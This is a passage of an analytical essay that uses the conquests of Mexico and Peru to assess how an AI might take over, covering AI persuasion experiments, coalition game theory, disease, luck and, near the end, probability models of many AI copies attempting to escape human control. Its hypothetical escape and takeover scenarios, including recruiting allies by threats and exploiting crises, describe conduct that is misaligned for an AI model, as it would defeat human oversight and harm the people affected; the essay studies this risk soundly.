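Cortés needed tens of thousands of people who could change their minds, and many of them did in June 1521. A leader with a loyal machine army would need far fewer. In the example, the newcomer's own strength would then make up most of the coalition, so its size would again depend heavily on the newcomer. But such a leader first needs people to build the machines, buy them and put them in charge, and those people can still refuse.

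An AI or its owner might also recruit people by persuading them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models set up to change their mind, and rated it again. Control groups had no such conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the team checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

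Talking to a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a short persuasive message it had written. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and telling a model which strategy to use raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. The best strategy was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model with every advantage tested would move people by an estimated 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Somewhat over a third of the effect remained a month later.

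Persuading people to change sides in an election seems harder. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had models argue for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

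These are large effects for one short conversation, and today's models are stronger than the ones in the experiments. But the participants had agreed to talk, nobody was arguing for the other side, and they risked nothing by changing an answer, whereas people who join a rebellion may be killed. The results suggest that AI could shift public opinion at the margin, but not that it could talk anyone into anything. Tlaxcala joined Cortés after several days of fighting in which it saw what his weapons could do, not because he argued well. A government is likewise more likely to side with an AI because the AI can win a war for it or shut down its power grid than because it argues well, and Shulman's scenario relies mainly on such offers and threats.

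### An interest in refusing

An obvious objection is that the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans were enemies, whereas all humans share an interest in keeping control of their future. If people could see that an AI was trying to take over, they would have good reason to unite against it. The usual reply is that the Mexica's neighbours also shared an interest in refusing to help the Spanish, and would have realised this if they had known what Spanish rule would bring.

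Even in hindsight, it isn't certain that the native allies were worse off for siding with Spain. Tlaxcala faced probable defeat by the Mexica if it did nothing. As Spain's ally, it kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century as what the Spaniards called an "Indian Republic". Stefan Rinke, whose history Dyck reviews, thinks life improved for some Nahuatl-speaking peoples after the Mexica fell, if only for a while. And keeping Cortés out wouldn't have kept other Spaniards or their diseases out for long. The case that the alliance did harm is stronger for the region as a whole than for Tlaxcala.

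A shared interest may also not be enough. Suppose ten states would each get 10 if all of them refused an AI's offer. A state that accepts gets 4 whatever the others do, and one that refuses while any other accepts gets nothing. It should refuse only if it thinks the chance that all the others will refuse is above 40%. If each of the other nine is 90% likely to refuse, the chance that they all will is:

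$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

Each state therefore accepts the AI's offer, although all of them would prefer that none did. This result depends on one defector being enough to ruin things for everyone. If the AI needed five states to succeed, refusing would be much safer. States can also make agreements and check whether others are keeping them.

The Mexica seem to have tried to form a common front against the Spaniards. According to later accounts, they offered Tlaxcala an alliance after driving the Spaniards out in 1520. Xicotencatl favoured it, but the other rulers refused. Cortés hanged Xicotencatl the following year, officially for desertion. Hassig is wary of this story because Cortés never mentions Xicotencatl's opposition and the accusations of treason appear decades later. If the offer was real, its refusal shows how hard it is for a people to ally with a power that has been trying to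 conquer them for sixty years.

People today have one advantage over the Tlaxcalans, who had nobody who could tell them what had happened on Hispaniola. Many people are already warning about AI takeover. But a government that expects to lose to a rival has a motive much like Tlaxcala's, and it may put off dealing with the warning until after the war.

### What counted as winning

The Spaniards took Tenochtitlan in 1521, but Restall calls the idea that they had then conquered Mexico a "myth of completion". On 13 August about a thousand of them were in the ruined city, in a country they didn't control. Texcoco and Tlaxcala were the powers best placed to dominate the region, and Texcoco's nobles helped rebuild part of the old empire. Campaigns in and around it went on for another 26 years, with Spaniards always in the minority, so Restall would date the conquest from 1517 to 1547. Another reader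 of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards at first left local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and that direct control took much longer.

Sharman argues more broadly that European power was limited. *Notes from Empires of the Weak*, Philobiblon's extracts from his book, quotes him as saying that from 1500 to 1750 Europeans couldn't defeat even middling powers elsewhere unless disease gave them a major advantage. In Asia they mostly held ports and sea routes, which they could do because local rulers cared little about the sea and tolerated them. The Portuguese lost armies in 1594, 1630 and 1638 trying to conquer the inland kingdom of Kandy, in today's Sri Lanka, and their commander died each time. The defenders had bows and spears, and ambushed them in the forested mountains. Spain and Portugal also spent far more on failed expeditions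 to North Africa than on their American ones.

This weakens Kokotajlo's use of Afonso, whose success looks more like a trading network that stronger neighbours allowed to exist.

When a reader raised similar doubts, Kokotajlo replied that he cares about when resistance stops being possible, not how long the Spaniards took to establish full control. If the people of a region have no realistic chance of expelling an invader after a certain date, he counts them as conquered by that date, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He wants to know how long people facing a dangerous AI would still be able to resist it. He also concedes that the Spaniards might have stayed in power because too few people wanted them gone.

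This is the right test for AI takeover, but it is much harder to apply than one based on the fall of a city, because the date depends on who might still join forces. In Peru, the Spaniards could clearly still have been driven out in 1536, four years after Cajamarca, when Manco came close to retaking Cuzco. In Mexico, the allies could have ended the siege in July 1521 by staying at home. A year later, Tlaxcala and Texcoco could probably still have driven out the Spaniards together, but no such alliance formed. After that, the chance shrank as epidemics spread and settlers arrived, and nobody at the time could have known exactly when it was gone.

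Tlaxcala did better than most native allies because the Spaniards continued to need its help. Its warriors fought in later Spanish conquests from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States, and its leaders cited this service when they asked the king to respect their privileges. People who helped an AI take power would have similar leverage while it needed them to run its power stations and fight its wars, but they would lose that leverage once machines could do the work.

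## Epidemic disease

Smallpox reached Mexico with the fleet that came to arrest Cortés. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a royal judge who sailed with it, reported to Charles V in August 1520 that indigenous auxiliaries from Cuba had carried the disease to the island of Cozumel and then to the mainland. Later chroniclers usually blamed a single Black slave. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) compares dozens of sixteenth-century texts, which differ on details such as who brought the disease but give a fairly clear timeline of the epidemic.

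| Date | The war | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| November 1519 | The Spaniards enter Tenochtitlan | Not yet in central Mexico |
| April–May 1520 | The rival Spanish fleet lands | Breaks out on the coast |
| 30 June 1520 | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out | Still moving slowly inland |
| September–December 1520 | The Spaniards recover in and around Tlaxcala | In Tenochtitlan for about sixty days |
| January 1521 | Cortés enters Texcoco unopposed | Many warriors are still too weak to fight |
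| May–August 1521 | The siege | The outbreak in the city ended months earlier |

Disease therefore played no part in the Spaniards' march inland or their first alliance with Tlaxcala, and it arrived too late to help them hold the city. It struck the Mexica while Cortés was recovering from his worst defeat. Some medical writers get the timing wrong. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a 2022 review, places the outbreak during the siege and calls it the "pivotal factor" in the Spanish victory.

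### How many people died

Francis Brooks, the historian who doubts that Cortés arrested Moctezuma so early, also doubts that smallpox was a catastrophe. He thinks the epidemic of 1520 was about as mild as those in Europe, and that later writers copied an exaggeration from Motolinía, a Franciscan friar who compared Mexico's sufferings to the plagues of Egypt. McCaa replies that several accounts are older than Motolinía's or independent of it. Nahuatl annals, which recorded each year's main events, often list smallpox under 1520, and the annals of one town, Tecamachalco, mention smallpox but not the Spanish invasion. McCaa also points out that Brooks relied on a careless abridgement of Motolinía. In the fuller text, Motolinía wrote that half the people died in some provinces and a little less in others, but the abridgement changed this to more than half in most provinces.

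McCaa concludes that between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range. The number of deaths is even less certain than the share. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, estimate 5 to 8 million deaths. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives the same figure and says it was a fifth to a third of 25 million people. But estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 range from 4.5 to 30 million, and five million deaths would exceed the lowest of these.

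Smallpox was probably much deadlier in Mexico than in Spain, where nearly everyone caught it as a child and the survivors were immune. In Mexico adults and children fell ill together, so there was often nobody to bring food and water, and many people starved. McCaa cites a study of an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, in which 24 of 421 patients who accepted nursing died (6%), compared with 74% in a smaller settlement that declined it. The two groups chose whether to accept nursing and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. The historian David S. Jones warns that the phrase "no immunity" mixes up genes, childhood exposure and the effects of hunger and exhaustion. The distinction matters because people can relieve hunger and nurse the sick even when they can't stop an infection.

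### Deaths during the war and afterwards

Most of the deaths from disease in Mexico came after the fall of Tenochtitlan, although popular accounts often explain the city's fall by saying that disease killed 90% of the population. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that an epidemic in 1545–48 killed up to 80% of the native population, and that another in 1576–78 killed about half of those who remained. If smallpox had killed 30% in 1520, and we ignore births and all other deaths, then out of every 100 people alive in 1519, 30 would have died in 1520, 56 in the 1540s and 7 in the 1570s, leaving 7. About two-thirds of the deaths would have come more than twenty years after the city fell.

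Historians' estimates of the population decline over the whole century mostly exceed 50%, and McCaa thinks it probably exceeded 75%. European diseases did not cause all of it. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that the later epidemics, called *cocoliztli* ("pest") in Nahuatl, were native haemorrhagic fevers spread by rodents and made worse by drought and forced labour. In 2018 other researchers found DNA from a relative of the typhoid bacterium in people buried during the 1545 epidemic, but *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, published in 2021, still describes the cause as unknown.

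The later collapse helps to explain how Spain kept Mexico, but not how Cortés took Tenochtitlan.

### How a shared epidemic could favour one side

Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* that disease may have weakened the Mexica and Spain's allies alike, and so did not determine the outcome. She is right if we consider only the number of fighters. Suppose 100,000 Mexica warriors faced 80,000 allies and 900 Spaniards, and smallpox killed 30% of everyone except the Spaniards. The Mexica would have had 1.24 warriors for each opponent before the epidemic and 1.23 after it.

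Even if both sides lost equally to disease, the deaths of rulers probably helped Cortés. Cuitlahuac, who succeeded Moctezuma and drove the Spaniards out, died of smallpox after only eighty days in power. A new Mexica ruler normally attacked a few subject towns to show that he was in command, but Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtemoc, had no time to do this before Cortés began to win the subject towns over one by one.

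Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued for the Spanish alliance, died in the epidemic, but only after persuading the other rulers to stand by Cortés. Cortés says that when rulers died elsewhere, people asked him to choose their successors. He had a motive to claim this, since he needed to justify appointing rulers without the king's permission. But if the claim is even partly true, the epidemic let him install friendly rulers in his allies' towns while it disrupted command in the enemy capital.

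The timing also helped Cortés. The Spaniards, most of whom were immune, were resting and collecting reinforcements while the people of Tenochtitlan were too ill to move. The outbreak came around the time of the maize harvest, so it may also have left the city with less food for the siege.

Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought under Cortés, later testified that the epidemic had killed many captains and warriors whom the Spaniards would otherwise have had to fight, and so hastened the end of the war. He was asking the crown for a reward at the time, so he had no reason to make the victory look easier than it was. His testimony is good evidence that smallpox helped the Spaniards, though not that Cortés would have lost without it.

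### The epidemic in Peru

Huayna Capac, the father of Atahualpa and Huascar, died in the 1520s, several years before Pizarro reached Cajamarca. According to EBSCO, a group of nobles asked the dying emperor to name an heir, and he chose his son Ninan Cuyochi, with Huascar as second choice. The nobles found that Ninan Cuyochi had already died in the epidemic, and when they returned to confirm the choice of Huascar, Huayna Capac was dead too. Huascar took the throne in Cuzco, but most of the army was in the north with Atahualpa. Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* adds that the half-brothers belonged to royal lineages that had been rivals for generations, and that the sources disagree about who attacked first.

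Many historians have identified the disease as smallpox, which could have spread overland from the Spanish settlements to the north. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats its arrival in the Andes before Pizarro as well documented. But in *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2013), McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez call the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". It consists mostly of brief remarks in chronicles, few of which clearly say that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. In a draft paper from the Interamerican Institute, Kiracofe and Marr suggest that he had bartonellosis, a native disease carried by sand flies. It can cause a fever and a severe rash, and has broken out in armies on the march.

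In July 2026 geneticists announced the first smallpox genomes from the early colonial Americas. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that they tested 13 people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile and found the virus in a man and a woman. Its ancestry shows that it came from Europe. But the two people lived sometime between 1492 and 1631, according to Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026), so the discovery can't show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro. The strain may have been less deadly than later ones, though one of the geneticists, quoted in The New York Times (2026), said that even a virus milder for Europeans could have done great harm to people with no previous exposure.

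The civil war is much better documented than the epidemic, and there is little evidence for a huge death toll among ordinary people before 1532. Covey told CIDRAP that census records from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in some thirty years, but most of that period came after the conquest. An epidemic could help Pizarro without killing half the population, because the deaths of the emperor and his heir were enough to start a succession crisis in an empire that already had rival royal families.

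If Kiracofe and Marr are right, the illness that divided the empire had nothing to do with Europeans. Pizarro would have benefited from the civil war just as much, but the disease would not count as a European advantage.

### Barnett and Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo's original post mentioned smallpox by name only once, saying it killed many people "on all sides". Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. He pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

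Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso in Asia, so Europeans could win without it. He added that even in the Americas, disease worked by causing chaos and reducing the enemy's strength, by no more than about 90%. His original claim was roughly that a force with a small advantage in technology and cunning could take over a region 10,000 times its size. To allow for disease, he changed this to a region 1,000 times its size in times of chaos, which he thought was almost as interesting.

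Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people hardly exists as a society, and that its chain of command has collapsed. He could imagine an Inca expedition conquering Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had died. Another reader suggested that Kokotajlo equated a 90% loss of people with a 90% loss of power, while Barnett thought such a society would lose 99.9% or more of its power, mainly because the survivors could no longer coordinate. Barnett agreed that this was a fair summary.

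A formula shows how much depends on this. Let s be the share of people who survive, and suppose that the odds against the invader fall from 10,000 to 1 to:

$$R = 10{,}000 \times s^{k}$$

If k is 1, power falls in proportion to population, as Kokotajlo assumed. If k is 3, losing 90% of the population reduces power by 99.9%, as in Barnett's view.

| Share of people who die | Odds if power falls with numbers (k = 1) | Odds if coordination collapses too (k = 3) |
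|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7,000 to 1 | 3,430 to 1 |
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | 1,250 to 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If 90% had died, Barnett's assumption would make the Spanish victory unsurprising, because soldiers with steel and horses had beaten worse odds than 10 to 1 in open country. Kokotajlo's division by ten is therefore wrong if coordination collapses faster than numbers. But later in the exchange he remembered the death toll as closer to 50%, and McCaa's range for 1520 suggests it was probably lower still in Mexico. At those levels, the odds remain in the thousands even on Barnett's assumption.

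However, the formula is too smooth, because coordination can fail suddenly if a few key people die, as seems to have happened in Peru, and can survive heavy losses if there is a clear successor. Barnett gave two other reasons to expect coordination to fail. People who didn't understand contagion might blame one another for an epidemic, whereas an invasion tends to unite them, and many survivors were blind or disabled. Kokotajlo accepted these points as evidence against his own argument.

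Kokotajlo also pointed out that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox arrived, though the Mexica had driven him out of Tenochtitlan by the time it reached the city. He predicted that small bands of adventurers had not conquered plague-stricken Europe, although the Black Death killed a comparable share of its people. That would show that an epidemic alone isn't enough for conquest. But no invaders with unfamiliar weapons landed in Europe in 1350, so the comparison can't show how much an epidemic helps such invaders.

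Kokotajlo used the disease argument to support his own side on Africa, arguing that if tropical diseases kept Europeans out, then European technology and cunning hadn't failed there on their own. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that disease could decide whether an invasion was possible at all. When Barnett objected that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, Kokotajlo replied that Malacca, at least, was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

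Barnett's best objection was that if the claim is that a small force can take over a society in complete disarray, then much of the takeover is due to the disarray, and anyone applying the claim to AI has to explain where the disarray would come from. This objection didn't depend on the arithmetic. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars and unrest are common enough, and that an AI might cause a pandemic.

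### An advantage that nobody planned

Smallpox reached Mexico by accident, with a Spanish expedition sent to stop Cortés, and Vázquez de Tapia credited God with the result. A less intelligent commander in Tlaxcala in the autumn of 1520 would have benefited just as much. To the extent that disease explains the conquest, then, the conquest is not evidence of what intelligence can achieve, whether human or artificial.

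An AI can't catch human diseases, so it would be even better protected from an epidemic than the Spaniards were. But the Spaniards depended on indigenous people for food and labour. In 1576 Sahagún feared that the native population would die out and that the land would return to wilderness because there were too few Spaniards to settle it. An epidemic would similarly threaten an AI that needs people to run its power stations.

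### A crisis that happens anyway

An AI system, or people using one, could exploit a crisis they had not caused, as Pizarro exploited the Inca civil war. The crisis might be a pandemic, a war or a financial collapse. Governments short of staff and time might also give AI more authority than they normally would, and fail to take it back.

Recent experience suggests that modern states can survive many deaths from disease. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of humanity, and states generally kept functioning. The share who died in Mexico in 1520 was probably more than a hundred times larger, so COVID-19 is weak evidence about how states would fare in a disaster on that scale. The Inca case also suggests that, whatever the kind of crisis, a country is safer if everyone knows who takes over when its leaders die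 and if that person can command the army.

### Harm caused on purpose

Barnett thought the conquest should lead people to ask whether AI could deliberately cause a pandemic. Unlike the smallpox epidemic of 1520, a deliberate pandemic would require a plan, so greater ability might matter a great deal. Evidence that AI could cause one has to come from tests of AI, because the history of Mexico can show only how much damage a disease can do.

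Most of the evidence so far concerns whether AI helps people who lack training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The AI made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of biology tasks. But only about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the whole set, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When results for separate tasks were pooled, the best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

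The trial is reassuring about novices using those models, but models have improved much since, and a trained biologist might get more out of them. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

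## Luck and the expeditions that failed

The conquerors had other luck besides smallpox. Cortés and Pizarro each came close to losing everything several times, and other commanders with similar men and weapons did lose everything.

### Near-defeats in Mexico

Hassig (2001), in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation*, looks for points where a small change would have ended the war in Mexico. In Cuba, someone warned Cortés, and he sailed just before the governor reached the harbour to stop him. On the Mexican coast, many of his men wanted to go home, and he stopped a mutiny by trying its leaders for treason and sentencing several to death. If the mutiny had succeeded, he would probably have had too few men to march inland. At Tlaxcala, a few more days of fighting would have used up his gunpowder.

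The season also helped Cortés. In central Mexico, large armies fought mainly from December to early April, when the harvest was in, the roads were dry and farmers were free to serve. Cortés landed in late April 1519, too late in the year for Moctezuma to send a large force to the coast easily. Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, calls this fortunate, but credits Cortés with later recognising the pattern and attacking when his opponents were in their fields. The final siege does not fit that account well, because it began when his allies needed to be farming and the lake was at its lowest, which hampered the brigantines. Hassig suspects that the indigenous leaders, who supplied nearly all the men, were in command by then.

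In May 1520 Cortés defeated Pánfilo de Narváez's larger force with 266 men, mostly through bribes and treachery. A month later he fled Tenochtitlan at midnight under cover of a thunderstorm. Hassig puts the Spanish dead at over 860, well above Townsend's figure, and the survivors at fewer than 500. Early in 1521 the Spaniards lost three more fights around the lake. At Iztapalapa the defenders let them into the city, then broke the dikes and flooded it. Cortés also discovered another plot among his own men and hanged its leader.

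Cortés deserves credit for surviving the two plots and for beating Narváez, although a less gullible opponent might have captured him. The storm and the landing date were luck. Tlaxcala's rulers made peace for their own reasons, so the peace was neither luck nor his achievement.

### If Cortés had died

Cortés came closest to capture or death on 30 June 1521, when the Mexica feigned a retreat on the causeway. He had a leg wound, and four warriors were dragging him away when a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea killed all four and died freeing him. Bernal Díaz says Olea had already rescued Cortés once, at Xochimilco.

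Hassig chooses this moment because it meets his two tests for a useful counterfactual. The change should be as small as possible, since every further change has consequences that nobody can trace. It should also be one the participants couldn't have foreseen. Clouds over Normandy on D-Day fail the second test, because both armies would have known about the weather and adjusted their plans.

In Hassig's alternative history, Olea isn't there and the Mexica sacrifice Cortés with the other captives. The allies leave, as most of them did in reality. The real allies came back after seeing the Spaniards hold their camps through four days of attacks. Without Cortés, he thinks, the Spaniards would have split into factions, retreated to the coast and sailed for Cuba, and the allies would have had no reason to return.

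The split is the least certain step. Pedro de Alvarado, Cristóbal de Olid and Gonzalo de Sandoval already commanded separate armies, and one of them might have taken over. But Olid rebelled even against Cortés three years later, so the three could plausibly have quarrelled over the command.

Hassig adds that killing Cortés wouldn't have changed much in the long run if most of his force had survived and returned with reinforcements under another commander. Spanish rule in Peru did survive after rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, but the comparison is only partial. By then the Spaniards had held Cuzco and Lima for years, while in June 1521 Cortés's coalition was in the middle of a siege and its members could leave.

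Pizarro had been lucky earlier. In 1527, on his second voyage south, his men were starving on an island off the coast, and the governor of Panama sent ships to bring them home. Only thirteen chose to stay with him, and they waited months for a ship to take them on to Peru. At Cajamarca he planned the ambush well, but he couldn't make Atahualpa enter the square. In 1536 Manco nearly drove the Spaniards out.

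Suppose Cortés had an 80% chance of surviving each of six crises: the mutiny, Tlaxcala, Narváez, the flight from Tenochtitlan, the second plot and the causeway. If the six were independent, his chance of surviving them all was:

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

An expedition with a 90% chance of getting through each of the six crises would have a 53% chance of getting through them all, and with a 70% chance in each, only 12%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a capable commander would do better than average in all six. But even with quite good odds in each crisis, the expedition as a whole could easily fail.

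### Thirteen expeditions

The table lists well-known expeditions to the American mainland that set out between 1517 and 1540 with enough armed men to fight a local power. It deliberately includes many failures, so its success rate isn't an estimate of how likely such expeditions were to succeed. The numbers are rounded, and chroniclers disagree about several of them.

| Expedition | European force | Local allies | Disease | Main opponents | Outcome |
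|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | None | No known effect | Maya | About half killed, leader died of wounds |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | 500, later 900 | Tens of thousands | Smallpox hit both sides | Mexica | Took Tenochtitlan |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | None | No known effect | Calusa | Driven off, leader died of a wound |
| Alvarado, Guatemala, from 1524 | 400 | Thousands of Nahuas, and at first the Kaqchikel Maya | Epidemic a few years earlier | K'iche' Maya | Early victories, then years of revolt |
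| Ayllón, south-eastern North America, 1526 | 600, including settlers | None | Killed many colonists | Local peoples, though hunger did more harm | About 150 survived |
| The Welsers, Venezuela, 1528–56 | Several forces of hundreds | Few, mostly forced porters | Killed many Europeans | Many small peoples | No empire found, colony lost |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 (two attempts) | 400 at first | Some Maya, second time only | Killed many Spaniards | Maya | Gave up twice |
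| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 inland | None | Weakened the Spaniards | Apalachee and others | Four known survivors |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at Cajamarca | Few at first, thousands later | Possible earlier epidemic | Incas | Seized the emperor, eventually the empire |
| Alvarado, northern Inca lands, 1534–35 | 500 | Over 1,000 forced recruits from Central America | Cold killed more | Mountains and rival Spaniards | Sold out to a rival |
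| Quesada, Colombian highlands, 1536–38 | 800, under 200 on arrival | Some after arrival | Killed many on the way | Muisca | Conquered the region |
| Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Over 600 | Few, mostly forced porters | Killed Soto, among others | Many chiefdoms | About half survived, no conquest |
| Montejo's son, Yucatán, 1540–47 | Several hundred | Several Maya provinces | Earlier epidemics | Other Maya provinces | Conquered the north |

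The books that Dyck reviews cover some of the less famous expeditions. Alvarado crossed the snowbound Andes, where many of his men froze, and found that Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had reached Quito first. The Welsers were bankers from Augsburg whose company governed Venezuela and traded in enslaved people. Even in Guatemala, "conquest" overstates Alvarado's success, because his Kaqchikel allies turned against him and one of their kings led a second uprising in 1533.

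In many of these failures, disease hurt the invaders more than it helped them. The successful expeditions also mostly found farming states with stored food and local people willing to join them, while the expeditions to Florida did not. So some commanders failed partly because they had chosen, or happened upon, places much harder to conquer than Mexico, and not just because they were unlucky.

### Why the winners look so able

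Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won, so drawing lessons from their expeditions alone introduces a selection effect. Suppose forty commanders each risk everything on a plan with a 10% chance of working. About four will win. A historian who studies only those four will find that all of them were bold and escaped disaster several times, and may conclude that boldness wins wars, even though the commanders who lost were just as bold.

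The documents add to the distortion. Conquistadors sent the crown "proofs of merit", petitions for titles and pensions in which they described their own decisions as brilliant and decisive. Men who died on failed expeditions, such as those in Florida, sent none. Success can also make improvised decisions look planned. Cañizares-Esguerra observes that the standard histories have Cortés enter Tenochtitlan intending to capture Moctezuma and rule through him, as Cortés himself claimed.

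One way to separate skill from luck is to see whether the same people kept winning. Kokotajlo was interested in testing great conquerors this way, using rankings that compare a general's victories with what an average replacement would have achieved. A rough check of the conquistadors shows that several succeeded in one place and failed in another. Soto made a fortune in Peru under Pizarro before his North American expedition failed. Alvarado won in Guatemala and failed in the Andes. Narváez helped to conquer Cuba, then lost to Cortés and later died on the Florida expedition. Cortés himself led a ruinous march to Honduras in 1524 and later founded a colony in Baja California that had to be abandoned for lack of food. The places and circumstances changed between expeditions, while the men became no less able or experienced, so place and circumstance seem to have mattered more than the commander.

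### Two empires out of two

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their success. He says the conquests were not a few successes among many failed attempts, and points out that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. When someone asked about failures after his 2020 talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

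The number is reasonable, since the table alone lists nine failed attempts (counting Montejo's two separately), but the description is wrong for several of them. Maya and Calusa warriors defeated Hernández de Córdoba and Ponce de León in battle, and the Maya fought Montejo for years.

His point about the Aztec and Inca empires is stronger, because they would stand out for their size even if they hadn't fallen. None of the nine failures was an attack on either capital, though the argument doesn't cover Afonso. But two successes out of two are weak evidence about the odds. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success, both would succeed about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

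The two conquests weren't independent trials either. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, and the gold of Mexico made it easier to find men and money for Peru. If Olea had reached Cortés a minute later, Pizarro would have had a disaster to learn from, and perhaps fewer backers. The fall of the Inca Empire is therefore weaker evidence than an independent conquest would be. It also doesn't show how likely a typical expedition was to succeed, because an empire falls if any one of the expeditions against it succeeds.

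### Was it inevitable?

When Townsend claims in *Burying the White Gods* that the Spaniards were bound to win, she is referring to those expeditions taken together. She argues that the outcome was no coincidence because Europeans also defeated large numbers of opponents elsewhere. One of her examples, Soto against "the Alabama Indians", is an odd choice because Soto won battles there but his army conquered nothing and left.

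Felipe Fernández-Armesto, who rejects the idea that Spaniards were superior or better equipped, treats the famous victories as exceptions. He suggests that without a few spectacularly successful conquistadors, indigenous peoples might have killed off all approaching colonisers, as Pacific islanders killed Captain Cook. *Burying the White Gods* calls such statements simply not believable. The comparison with Cook also counts against his suggestion, because Hawaiians killed Cook in 1779 but the United States still annexed their islands in 1898.

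Part of the disagreement disappears once the chance of one expedition is kept apart from the chance that some expedition succeeds. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose each expedition against Mexico had a 10% chance and Spain would have allowed twenty of them. Then:

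$$P = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Fernández-Armesto describes successes as rare, which suggests that nine expeditions in ten would have failed, but Mexico would very probably have fallen anyway, as Townsend says. Hassig similarly thinks one soldier's arrival may have saved the expedition of 1521, but in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* he calls Spanish expansion into the mainland probably inevitable, because the Spanish population in the Caribbean was growing and greedy. He says it hardly matters whether the conquest came a few years earlier or later.

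The formula applies only if someone keeps trying, so it doesn't settle the dispute. There is good reason to think Spaniards would have kept trying. According to World History Encyclopedia, expeditions were expensive and an adventurer had a small chance of reaching the Americas, surviving and returning home, so monarchs preferred to let private adventurers carry the risk in return for recognition if they succeeded. A failure ruined the adventurer but cost the crown little. In Yucatán, for example, the Montejo family failed twice before conquering the north on the third attempt, though an independent Maya kingdom survived in the forests farther south until 1697.

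The formula also assumes that p stays the same across expeditions. If the Mexica had killed Cortés in 1521, the next expedition would have faced people who knew about horses and ambushes and owned some captured swords. It might also have faced a population weakened by further epidemics. Townsend's word "inevitable" holds only if the epidemics would have helped the Spanish at least as much as experience and captured weapons helped the Mexica, or if Spanish technology was good enough to win anyway. That is plausible, but she can't show it from the expedition that succeeded.

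### Many attempts by AI

With AI, the number of attempts could be enormous. Several companies train advanced systems, each system can run as thousands of copies, and each copy may have many opportunities to escape human control. A single escape would be enough if people couldn't reverse it. If each opportunity had an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 opportunities would be about 63%.

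But copies of one system aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain plan can't work at all, and a 50% chance that it works one time in five. The first copy to try it has a 10% chance of success, just like an expedition in the Mexican example. After twenty copies have tried, though, the overall chance is only:

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{20}) \approx 0.49$$

The figure was 88% with independent attempts. If the plan has a fatal flaw, having another copy of the same AI system try it again won't help. Different systems with different plans are more like separate expeditions.

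Failures also warn the defenders. If each failure multiplies the next attempt's chance by r, the overall chance becomes:

$$P = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n}\left(1 - p\,r^{\,k-1}\right)$$

Here k is the attempt number, and the large symbol means the product of the terms for all n attempts. The table starts from a 10% chance at the first attempt.

| After each failure, the next attempt's chance | Overall chance after 10 attempts | After 20 | After 100 |
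|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 65% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Falls by a fifth | 37% | 40% | 40% |
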